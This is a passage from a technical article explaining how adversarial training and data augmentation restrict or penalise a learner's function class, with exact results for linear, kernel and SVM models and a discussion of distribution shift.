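# Adversarial training and data augmentation as restrictions on the function class, and their effect under distribution shift

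## Function classes, data augmentation and distribution shift

In data augmentation, a developer trains a machine learning model on altered copies of its examples, usually keeping the original labels, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is mirrored or missing a corner. Adversarial training is a related method in which an algorithm searches a permitted set of small alterations at each step for the one that raises the model's error most, and the model trains on the example altered in that way. Augmentation is older, and *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) traces it back to LeNet, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits, whose makers added distorted images to the originals.

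Many researchers regard adversarial training and data augmentation as forms of regularisation, meaning that they narrow the set of functions a learner can end with or penalise some of those functions. This matters under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on has a different distribution from the training data. Many functions fit any given training set, and some of them fail on the later data. A method that removes those functions should raise accuracy under shift, but one that removes the wrong functions will have no effect or lower accuracy.

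### Choosing a function from a class

A supervised learner receives $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$, and returns a function $f$ that predicts $y$ from $x$. The functions it can choose from make up its function class, $\mathcal{F}$. In linear regression, the class contains every weighted sum of the inputs. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, it contains every function the network can produce by varying its weights. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures the error of each prediction. The goal is a small expected loss $R(f)$ over the distribution the examples come from. That distribution is unknown, so the learner instead minimises the average loss on the sample, $\hat R(f)$. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

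How far does the result fall short? Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall in two. Write $f^*$ for the best function of any kind, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$ for the best one in the class and $f_n$ for the one that training returns. Then, on average over training sets,

$$R(f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f^*_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

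Approximation error arises because the class excludes the best function. Estimation error arises because the sample is finite, so too many functions fit it about equally well and the learner picks a wrong one. A larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. For linear models with $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, an elementary upper bound on estimation error is a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving the bound takes four times the data. Bottou and Bousquet add a third term, optimisation error, for algorithms that stop before they reach the minimum.

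Large neural networks fit this picture badly, since they can fit even random labels and still predict well when the labels are real. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the size of the class is the wrong thing to count. He works from an old bound for countable classes. Give each function a weight $\pi(f)$ before seeing any data, with the weights summing to one. If the loss varies over a range $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

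$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{\pi(f)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the class, so a function with a high prior weight gets a tight guarantee even in a very large class. Wilson illustrates this by fitting polynomials of order 2, of order 15, and of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of the coefficient. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two across data of varying amount and complexity. He concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that a preference among functions is enough. That may well be right when test data come from the training distribution, as both analyses assume, but this assumption fails under distribution shift.

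### Three ways to restrict a learner

Take a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a developer who wants it to ignore $x_2$.

She can impose a hard constraint, $w_2 = 0$, which removes every other function from the class, or she can keep the whole class and add a penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss, which discourages reliance on $x_2$. Bottou and Bousquet point out that minimising the loss over functions with $\Omega(f) \le c$, for some measure of complexity $\Omega$, gives the same answer as minimising the loss plus $\lambda\Omega(f)$ for a suitable $\lambda$. This equivalence is guaranteed when the problem is convex, as it is here. The constraint $w_2 = 0$ corresponds to the limit $\lambda \to \infty$.

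Or she can change the data and touch neither the class nor the loss. Say the loss is squared error and she adds fresh random noise $\eta$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to $x_2$ each time the model sees an example. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big(y - w_1x_1 - w_2(x_2+\eta)\big)^2 = (y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2 + \sigma^2w_2^2,$$

which is the penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Now say that she instead pairs each example with a copy in which $x_2$ has the opposite sign and the label stays the same. The average loss over the pair is

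$$(y - w_1x_1)^2 + w_2^2x_2^2.$$

Here $w_2$ appears only in the last term, so the best choice is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the same fit as the hard constraint. One augmentation acts as a penalty and the other as a constraint. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, analyse a much wider range of random augmentations in linear models. They find that these augmentations penalise squared weights and reshape the data's covariance, and that the reshaping can help or hurt.

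For example, let $y = x_1 + u$, where $x_1$ and $u$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, and let $x_2$ equal $u$ throughout the training data. With plenty of data, training gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1/(1+\lambda)$. After the distribution shifts, $x_2$ equals $-u$.

| Treatment of $x_2$ | $w_2$ | Mean squared error, training distribution | Mean squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
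| No restriction | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty $\lambda=1$, or noise of variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Penalty $\lambda=9$, or noise of variance 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Hard constraint, or sign flips | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$x_1$ is called a core feature because its relationship to the label is the same in every distribution, and $x_2$ is called a spurious feature because it is merely correlated with the label in the training data. Each tightening of the restriction on the function class makes the model worse on the training distribution and better after the shift. If $x_2$ had still equalled $u$ after the shift, the same tightening would have made the model worse there too.

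### Four training objectives

Write $A(x)$ for a randomly altered copy of $x$. Ordinary training solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training on augmented data averages the loss over alterations and keeps the label:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_A\,\ell(f(A(x_i)), y_i).$$

In practice the developer draws a few copies, often along with the original, and the average is approximate.

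Consistency regularisation uses the altered copies differently. It applies the ordinary loss to the originals and adds a charge, measured by some distance $\varrho$, for treating an example and its copy differently:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\,\varrho\big(f(x_i), f(A(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, penalize the distance between the model's internal representations of the original and augmented inputs. They also study the limit of infinite $\lambda$, where the penalty becomes a hard constraint that the representations be equal. In the two-input model, requiring $f$ to give equal outputs before and after a sign flip means $2w_2x_2 = 0$, which again gives $w_2 = 0$. The penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled data.

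Adversarial training replaces the average over alterations with a maximum:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x_i+\delta), y_i).$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted size of an alteration, measured in a stated norm. Image researchers often use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The choice of norm determines which functions adversarial training penalizes heavily. In a linear model, the largest output change that an alteration of size one can cause is the dual norm of the weights. For $\ell_\infty$, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Exact equivalences between adversarial training and penalties depend on this dual norm.

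Most of this fits into a single scheme, vicinal risk minimisation, which replaces each training example with a distribution over its neighbourhood and minimises the average loss there. *mixup* (2017) starts from this scheme, and *Mixup Regularization* (2025) counts both augmentation and adversarial training as forms of it. That classification is a little too broad, because the neighbourhood stays fixed through training in ordinary augmentation but depends on the current model in adversarial training, since the worst alteration for one function can be harmless to another.

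### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network no formula gives the worst alteration, so developers search for it, usually with projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the method standard for this purpose. The search starts at a random point within the permitted set around $x$ and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

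The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Each pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. After a few rounds, the model takes an ordinary training step on the altered image, and the process repeats with the next batch. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

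The search may miss the alteration that maximizes the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that the search gets close to the maximum, though they grant that a rare and much worse alteration could exist. When they weakened the search during training by taking one large gradient step instead of several small ones, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of alterations it produced, did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to the full search. The restriction that training imposes on the function class can therefore differ from the one the objective specifies.

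The smallest networks trained on handwritten digits against the full search for adversarial perturbations ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier by ordinary training. This looks like an extreme case of approximation error, in which a small class may contain accurate functions and stable functions but none that is usefully both.

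### Common augmentations

- Noise: add a small random number to each input value.
- Crops and flips: cut out a random part of the image, or mirror it.
- Masking: blank out random input values, or a whole patch of the image (the variant known as cutout).
- Mixup: blend two examples, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
- Automatically chosen policies: let a search algorithm pick which alterations to combine, where a human expert would otherwise choose by hand.

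Yang, Dong and colleagues call an alteration $A$ label-invariant when it leaves the true distribution of the label unchanged, so that $P(y\mid x) = P(y\mid A(x))$. The more common term is label-preserving. An augmentation without this property is misspecified. Mirroring preserves the label of a cat photograph, but it is misspecified for the letter "b" because it turns it into a "d". The definition doesn't cover mixup, which changes the label on purpose.

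Masking, cutout and mixup do more than enlarge the sample. Lin and colleagues object to the older intuition that augmentation works by supplying more data from the same distribution, because these methods produce inputs quite unlike anything in the original data and still help.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. An object classifier trained on cartoons and tested on sketches faces this shift, since a drawn horse is labelled a horse in either style. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate diversity shift, its term for a shift in which a feature irrelevant to the label takes values not seen in training.

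A shift in spurious correlation changes how features correlate with labels without changing the range of values they take. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label differently in training and at test time. The table above shows a shift of this kind. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that methods that do well under diversity shift tend to do badly under correlation shift, and vice versa, so an average over benchmarks can hide two opposite results.

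The proportions of groups can change while the distribution within each group stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children. Its accuracy is 92.5% in a hospital where 90% of patients are adults, but 82.5% in one where half are children. When the groups are the labels themselves, this change is called label shift, one of the standard categories in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). When each group combines a label with a spurious feature, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, a change in proportions is also a shift in spurious correlation.

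The same survey lists concept shift, where the correct answer to a question changes. For example, after the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris to Miami, a model trained before the move still answers "Paris". No restriction on functions of the question alone can fix this error, because the model lacks the information that he moved.

### What to measure, and two questions

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on unattacked test data from a shifted distribution. A generally better model may also do better on such data, so some comparisons use effective robustness, which is the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicts. Adversarial robustness is accuracy when someone alters each test input to cause an error. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered test images and 45.8% on images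 altered by a 20-step search, while their wider network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. None of these figures is an out-of-distribution accuracy, because all three come from the ordinary test set. Detecting inputs unlike the training data is a separate task. A model can flag such inputs perfectly while its predictions on them are no better than chance.

Yang, Han and colleagues list data augmentation and adversarial training among the methods for improving out-of-distribution accuracy. They argue that adversarial training makes decision boundaries smoother and so less sensitive to shifts in the input. Xin and colleagues doubt that small perturbations can represent a shift as large as a change of background. The dispute depends on whether training on altered data narrows the set of functions available to the learner or penalizes them differently, and whether this restriction excludes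 the functions that fail under the shift in question.

In the two-input model both answers were yes, because the developer knew which input to add noise to. If she had added noise of variance 1 to $x_1$ instead, she would still have restricted the function class. But training would have halved $w_1$ and left $w_2$ at 1, and the error after the shift would have risen from 4 to 4.25.

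## Exact results for adversarial training and random noise

In the two-input model, the developer altered only one input. Adversarial training and ordinary input noise alter every input, and for a linear model a few lines of algebra give the resulting penalty. The same algebra applies to kernel methods if the features are altered instead of the inputs. A different argument covers binary classifiers of any form.

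### The dual form and its random counterpart

Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$ and write $r = y - w\cdot x$ for the residual, the signed error on one example. An alteration $\delta$ changes the residual to $r - w\cdot\delta$. By the definition of the dual norm $\|w\|_*$, an alteration of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and some alteration reaches that limit. Its mirror image $-\delta$ reaches the limit in the other direction, so an adversary can always push the residual further from zero:

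$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases most of its analysis on this identity, the dual form. It removes the search for the worst alteration and leaves a convex problem that a standard solver can solve.

Random noise leads to a simpler penalty. In the two-input model, noise on $x_2$ added $\sigma^2w_2^2$ to the loss, and independent noise $\eta$ of the same kind on every input adds one such term per weight:

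$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big(y - w\cdot(x+\eta)\big)^2 = r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

Averaged over the training set, this is ridge regression, the standard name for least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Compare it with the expanded dual form:

$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

The middle term has no counterpart under noise, because noise pushes the prediction towards the label as often as away from it, while an adversary always pushes it away. A small radius therefore increases the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while small noise increases it only in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The middle term also makes the penalty grow with the size of the residual, which explains most of the differences between adversarial training and ordinary penalties.

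For example, take a residual of 0.5, weights $(2, -1)$ and a radius of 0.1.

| Alteration | Size of the weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $0.5^2 = 0.25$ |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 per input | $\|w\|_2^2 = 5$ | $0.25 + 0.01\times5 = 0.30$ |
| 2-norm adversary | $\|w\|_2 \approx 2.24$ | $(0.5+0.224)^2 \approx 0.52$ |
| Max-norm adversary | $\|w\|_1 = 3$ | $(0.5+0.3)^2 = 0.64$ |

The max-norm ($\ell_\infty$) adversary lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which cuts the prediction by 0.3. The 2-norm adversary must keep the total change within a length of 0.1, so it moves the first input by 0.089 and the second by 0.045. The noise moves the input further than the 2-norm adversary does, by a root-mean-square length of 0.14, but does much less damage because its direction is independent of the weights.

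### Why the max-norm adversary favours sparse weights

A max-norm adversary can move every input by $\varepsilon$ at once, so each input with a nonzero weight adds $\varepsilon|w_j|$ to the damage. Suppose that $x_2$ always equals $0.9x_1$ and the model has to output $x_1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.55, 0.50)$ both do this. Splitting the weight raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.05 but lowers the 2-norm from 1 to about 0.74. Training against a max-norm adversary therefore favours the single weight, while training against a 2-norm adversary favours the split.

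When the max norm bounds the perturbation, shrinking a weight reduces the damage from the perturbation at the same rate however small the weight already is, so training sets a weight to zero if it helps the fit too little. When the 2-norm bounds the perturbation, shrinking a weight reduces the damage more slowly as the weight nears zero, as long as some other weight is nonzero, so training leaves many small weights.

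*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) makes this precise for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The number of inputs stays fixed while the sample size $n$ grows and the perturbation radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 1/2$ with ℓ∞-perturbations, a weight whose true value is zero can have a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero in the limit. Xie and Huo find no such effect for $p$-norms with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. If the radius shrinks faster, adversarial training has the same limiting distribution as ordinary training, and if it shrinks more slowly, bias dominates the sampling error. Even at $\gamma = 1/2$, the method does not reliably identify the correct set of inputs. Xie and Huo fix this by adding a second step that rescales the perturbation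 of each input using the weights from an ordinary fit.

### Agreement with lasso and ridge regression

Lasso is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$. The dual norm for a max-norm adversary is also $\|w\|_1$, so the two methods look alike, as do ridge regression and training against a 2-norm adversary. They are not identical. Averaging the dual form over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Big)\|w\|_* \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

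and the coefficient on the norm contains the mean absolute residual, which itself depends on $w$. If that mean were constant, the last two terms would simply grow with the norm, and adversarial training would pass through the same solutions as lasso or ridge regression.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the mean absolute residual is constant when the labels are positive, each input feature averages zero over the training set, and the solution satisfies $\|w\|_* \le \min_i |y_i|/\|x_i\|$. Under this bound, no prediction exceeds its label in absolute value, so every residual is nonnegative and the mean absolute residual is the mean label minus the mean prediction. The mean prediction is zero because the features average zero, which leaves the mean label. Each radius corresponds to some lasso penalty $\lambda$, though no formula gives the conversion.

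The exact match holds only under these narrow and unusual conditions. The model has no intercept, so its predictions average zero even though the labels are all positive. Centring the labels, as is usual, would violate the conditions. An approximate match holds much more widely. Ribeiro and colleagues give a looser argument that, for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the solutions roughly agree in large samples whatever the signs of the labels.

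They compare the methods on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a label that measures disease progression. They trace each coefficient as the radius or the penalty varies. The paths for lasso and max-norm adversarial training are almost indistinguishable, even over the range where predictions exceed some labels. This is only one dataset, and it is a favourable test because it meets the conditions on sign and centring.

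Ridge regression and 2-norm adversarial training also follow similar paths until the radius becomes large. In an earlier preprint, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, report that all ten coefficients collapse to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas the ridge coefficients only decay. The 2023 paper supplies the exact condition. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Zero weights are optimal if and only if

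$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

with the numerator measured in the adversary's norm. To see why, start at $w = 0$ and take a small step $tu$. The squared error falls at first by $2t\,u\cdot X^\top y/n$, and the adversary adds $2t\varepsilon\|u\|_*\|y\|_1/n$. Above this radius no direction $u$ pays for itself. Lasso also reaches zero at a finite penalty, but ridge regression never does unless its solution was zero to begin with.

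### The threshold radius and minimum-norm interpolation

When a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the labels exactly. As their penalties vanish, ridge regression and lasso approach the exact fit with the smallest norm. Adversarial training arrives there while the radius is still positive. Assuming that the training inputs are linearly independent, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

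$$0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ solves the dual problem of maximising $\alpha\cdot y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\| \le 1$. Its entry $\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the smallest norm changes as the label $y_i$ changes.

The threshold comes from the middle term of the dual form. If a model that fits the data exactly, with norm $N$, is changed to miss example $i$ by a small amount $t$ in the direction that shrinks the norm, the norm falls by $|\alpha_i|t$. To first order, the new residual raises the adversarial loss by $2\varepsilon Nt/n$ and the smaller norm lowers it by $2\varepsilon^2N|\alpha_i|t$. The miss therefore reduces the loss only if $\varepsilon > 1/(n|\alpha_i|)$. In ridge regression, the same miss adds only $t^2/n$ to the squared error, which for small $t$ is less than the reduction in the penalty, so any positive penalty produces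 some training error.

The effect appears even with a single training example that has label 1 and an input $x$ of length one. The best weights are a multiple $ax$ of the input, and the loss against a 2-norm adversary of radius $\varepsilon$ is $(|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|)^2$. The minimum is at $a = 1$, which fits the example exactly, when $\varepsilon < 1$, and at $a = 0$ when $\varepsilon > 1$. Ridge regression instead gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which decreases smoothly from 1 toward 0 as $\lambda$ grows.

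In simulations with 60 examples and 200 random inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training error under adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, while the error under lasso and ridge regression approached zero gradually. They found the same transition in four other settings, including the prediction of a wheat trait from genetic data. In all five settings, the threshold radius grew relative to the typical size of an input as the number of inputs per example increased, so more heavily overparameterised linear models fit their training data exactly over a wider range of radii.

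Changing the radius below the threshold therefore does not change the amount of regularisation. Training still gives the same function, one of the many that fit the training labels perfectly, including their noise. In the wheat data, lasso and max-norm adversarial training with well-chosen settings clearly beat the minimum-norm fit when the model used 1,000 genetic markers, though the gap closed as the number of markers rose.

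The radius can be chosen without knowing the noise level. Suppose the labels come from a true linear model with weights $w^\circ$ plus noise $e_i$. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the prediction error on the training inputs whenever the max-norm radius exceeds $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/\|e\|_1$. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. With Gaussian noise and $d$ bounded inputs, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is enough. Lasso's corresponding guarantee requires a penalty proportional to the noise level, which the analyst rarely knows. The difference again comes from the middle term, because noisier labels leave larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty. In large samples, the recommended radius is above the interpolation threshold, so the trained model no longer fits the labels exactly.

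### Kernel methods

A kernel method fits a linear model to a transformed input $\phi(x)$, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The fitted function is nonlinear in $x$ but linear in $\phi(x)$, and its size has a natural measure, the norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ of the kernel's function space. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, carry the dual form over by letting the adversary alter $\phi(x)$ directly:

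$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon}\big(y - \langle f, \phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y-f(x)| + \varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2.$$

Kernel ridge regression penalises the same norm but adds the penalty outside the squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the new objective by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions, reweighting the examples after each one. As in the linear case, they can set the radius without knowing the noise level. In their simulations, their method with the default radius often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

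The formula is exact for an adversary who alters the features, who can reach points that correspond to no input. An adversary who alters $x$, the kind most people have in mind, can only reach points of the form $\phi(x+\delta)$. For this adversary, the formula gives an upper bound on the worst loss over input changes that move $\phi(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the bound can be very loose. For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$, an input change $\delta$ moves the features by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2}}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of norm up to about 0.07. No input change moves the features by as much as $\sqrt2$, so a feature radius of $\sqrt2$ covers every possible input.

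### Support vector machines and the shape of the perturbation set

So far each example has had its own radius. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) instead limits the total size of the perturbations across all examples, which gives an exact penalty for a classifier.

A linear support vector machine predicts a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $w\cdot x + b$. It uses the hinge loss $h(x,y) = \max(1 - y(w\cdot x+b),\, 0)$, which is zero for an example on the correct side with a margin of at least one and rises linearly from there. Xu and colleagues prove that if no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

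$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i h(x_i-\delta_i,\, y_i) = \sum_i h(x_i,y_i) + c\,\|w\|_*.$$

The right-hand side is the standard support vector machine objective, up to the choice of norm and whether it is squared. The proof uses the fact that the data are not separable, so every linear classifier misclassifies at least one example. The hinge loss increases linearly on such an example, so using the whole budget on it adds exactly $c\|w\|_*$. The hinge loss never increases faster than this, so no other division of the budget adds more.

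An adversary who can alter only one example therefore produces the same penalty as one who can spread alterations over the whole dataset, so a penalty doesn't uniquely determine which threat the model defends against.

If each of $m$ examples has its own radius $c$, the perturbations can total $mc$, and the penalty can be $m$ times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative for uncoordinated noise, but standard adversarial training uses this set of perturbations. For the hinge loss, the general dual form in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from every margin. An example whose margin is larger than $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ then adds nothing to the loss, so the strength of the penalty depends on how many examples lie near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

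The assumption that the data are not separable is a limitation, because training data are always separable with a Gaussian kernel. Xu and colleagues note that the penalty may then be only an upper bound, since the adversary can use up part of its budget moving an example to the point where the hinge loss starts to rise.

In regression, too, the penalty depends on how the adversary may combine its alterations. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that giving each input variable its own budget, spread over all the examples, recovers lasso exactly, up to a rescaling of $\lambda$. Adversarial training instead gives each example its own budget, spread over all the inputs, so its path on the diabetes data resembles the lasso path but is not identical to it. The penalty also depends on the loss. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) proves that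 the penalty is exact for regression with absolute error and a separate budget for each example. This is because, without the square, the worst-case loss in the dual form is $|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which has no middle term.

### Any binary classifier: the perimeter penalty

In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) do not assume a linear model. They describe a binary classifier by the set $A$ of inputs it labels 1, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The adversary can move an input by any distance less than $\varepsilon$.

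An input that the classifier already gets wrong costs 1 with or without an adversary. An input that it gets right becomes an error exactly when the other side of the decision boundary is less than $\varepsilon$ away. Therefore

$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{ordinary error} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big) + P\big(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

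where $A^c$ is the set of inputs with label 0. The bracket is the probability that an example lies in a strip along the boundary, on the correct side. Dividing by the width of the strip turns this into a kind of length, so Bungert and colleagues call it a perimeter. It is nonlocal because it depends on everything within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The identity is exact at every radius and for any way of measuring distance, and it holds for a finite training set as well as for a continuous distribution.

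This perimeter depends on the data, so a long, jagged boundary adds nothing to it in a region without examples, while even a short boundary adds a lot if it passes through many correctly classified examples. Bungert and colleagues also prove that, in Euclidean space, some optimal classifier under adversarial training has a boundary that is smooth in a technical sense, even if the best classifier without an adversary has a ragged one.

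One of their examples has a point with label 0 at $-1$ and a point with label 1 at $+1$. When the radius $\varepsilon$ is below 1, any classifier that correctly labels everything within $\varepsilon$ of each point has zero ordinary error and zero perimeter penalty, whatever it does elsewhere. A classifier with its boundary at zero is one of these. Once the radius passes 1, the two neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier can have an adversarial error below one half. On a finite training set with well-separated classes, a small perimeter penalty therefore constrains an unrestricted classifier only near the training points, and any further preference among classifiers has to come from the model or the training algorithm.

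The small-radius limit is more informative when the distribution is continuous. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary one, in a sense designed for minimisation problems. If the class densities, each scaled by how common the class is, are continuous, the limit weights each piece of boundary by their sum. This matches the strip picture, where each side of the boundary contributes a strip of width $\varepsilon$ filled with one class. When the densities jump, the weight can also depend on which way the boundary faces. The theorem requires a bounded domain and a combined density that stays above some positive number, which rules out empty gaps between the classes.

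Bungert and Stinson deduce, under further conditions, that as the radius shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to a classifier with the smallest perimeter among those with the lowest ordinary error. Similarly, in linear regression with more weights than examples, adversarial training only chooses among the solutions with the lowest ordinary error, but this holds exactly at every radius up to $\bar\varepsilon$, not just in the limit.

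### What the proofs assume

The regression results depend on linearity, because in a linear model the same alteration, up to its sign, is worst for every example. In a neural network the worst direction varies by input, and the penalty becomes a first-order approximation. The general dual form also requires a convex loss, which guarantees that the worst case lies at one of the two extreme outputs, $w\cdot x \pm \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The perimeter identity requires neither linearity nor convexity, so it also holds for a network's decision regions. But the results about optimal classifiers assume that any region can be chosen, while a network can produce only some regions and is trained on a smoother loss than the number of errors.

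These theorems describe the function that training returns but don't involve a shifted test distribution, so that function may or may not suit later data. Consider the two-input model with Gaussian $x_1$ and $u$, where $y = x_1 + u$, and $x_2 = u$ before the shift and $-u$ after it. With unlimited data, max-norm adversarial training at any radius up to $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.56$ returns $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, as ordinary training does, and the error after the shift stays at 4. Adding noise of variance 1 to both inputs halves both weights and lowers the error to 2.5, still worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero. Both methods treat the core and spurious features alike because the norm gives the two inputs equal weight.

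Xu and colleagues come closest to addressing distribution shift. They treat the test set as an altered copy of the training set. If the alterations total at most $c$, the penalty $c\|w\|_*$ bounds the increase in total hinge loss. This bound is useful when test examples lie close to training examples with the same label. In the two-input model, however, reversing $x_2$ moves the average example by about 1.6, which exceeds 0.89, the radius above which max-norm adversarial training sets both weights to zero.

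## Exact results for augmentation as an invariance constraint

A designed augmentation is more selective than a norm-bounded adversary. For example, a developer who mirrors photographs wants the model to ignore only the difference between left and right. If the model must treat each example and its altered copy identically, the function class excludes every function that distinguishes them. For linear models, a short calculation shows how much this shrinks the class and reduces the error.

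### Counting the directions an augmentation removes

Yang, Dong and colleagues consider linear regression with $d$ inputs and labels $y_i = w^\circ\cdot x_i + e_i$, where $w^\circ$ holds the true weights and the noise $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Each of the $n$ examples comes with a few altered copies $x_{ij}$. A hard consistency constraint requires $w\cdot x_{ij} = w\cdot x_i$, which is the same as

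$$w\cdot(x_{ij}-x_i) = 0 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

The constraint requires $w$ to be orthogonal to each difference $x_{ij}-x_i$. If these differences span $d_{\text{aug}}$ dimensions, the weights that satisfy the constraint form a subspace of dimension $d-d_{\text{aug}}$. If the augmentation is label-preserving, $w^\circ$ lies in that subspace, so the constraint removes only wrong functions and adds no approximation error.

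It also lowers estimation error. Least squares projects the vector of labels onto the space of predictions that the model can produce. The noiseless labels already lie in that space, so the only error is the projection of the noise. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the projected noise has an expected squared length of $k\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ gives the excess error under the constraint:
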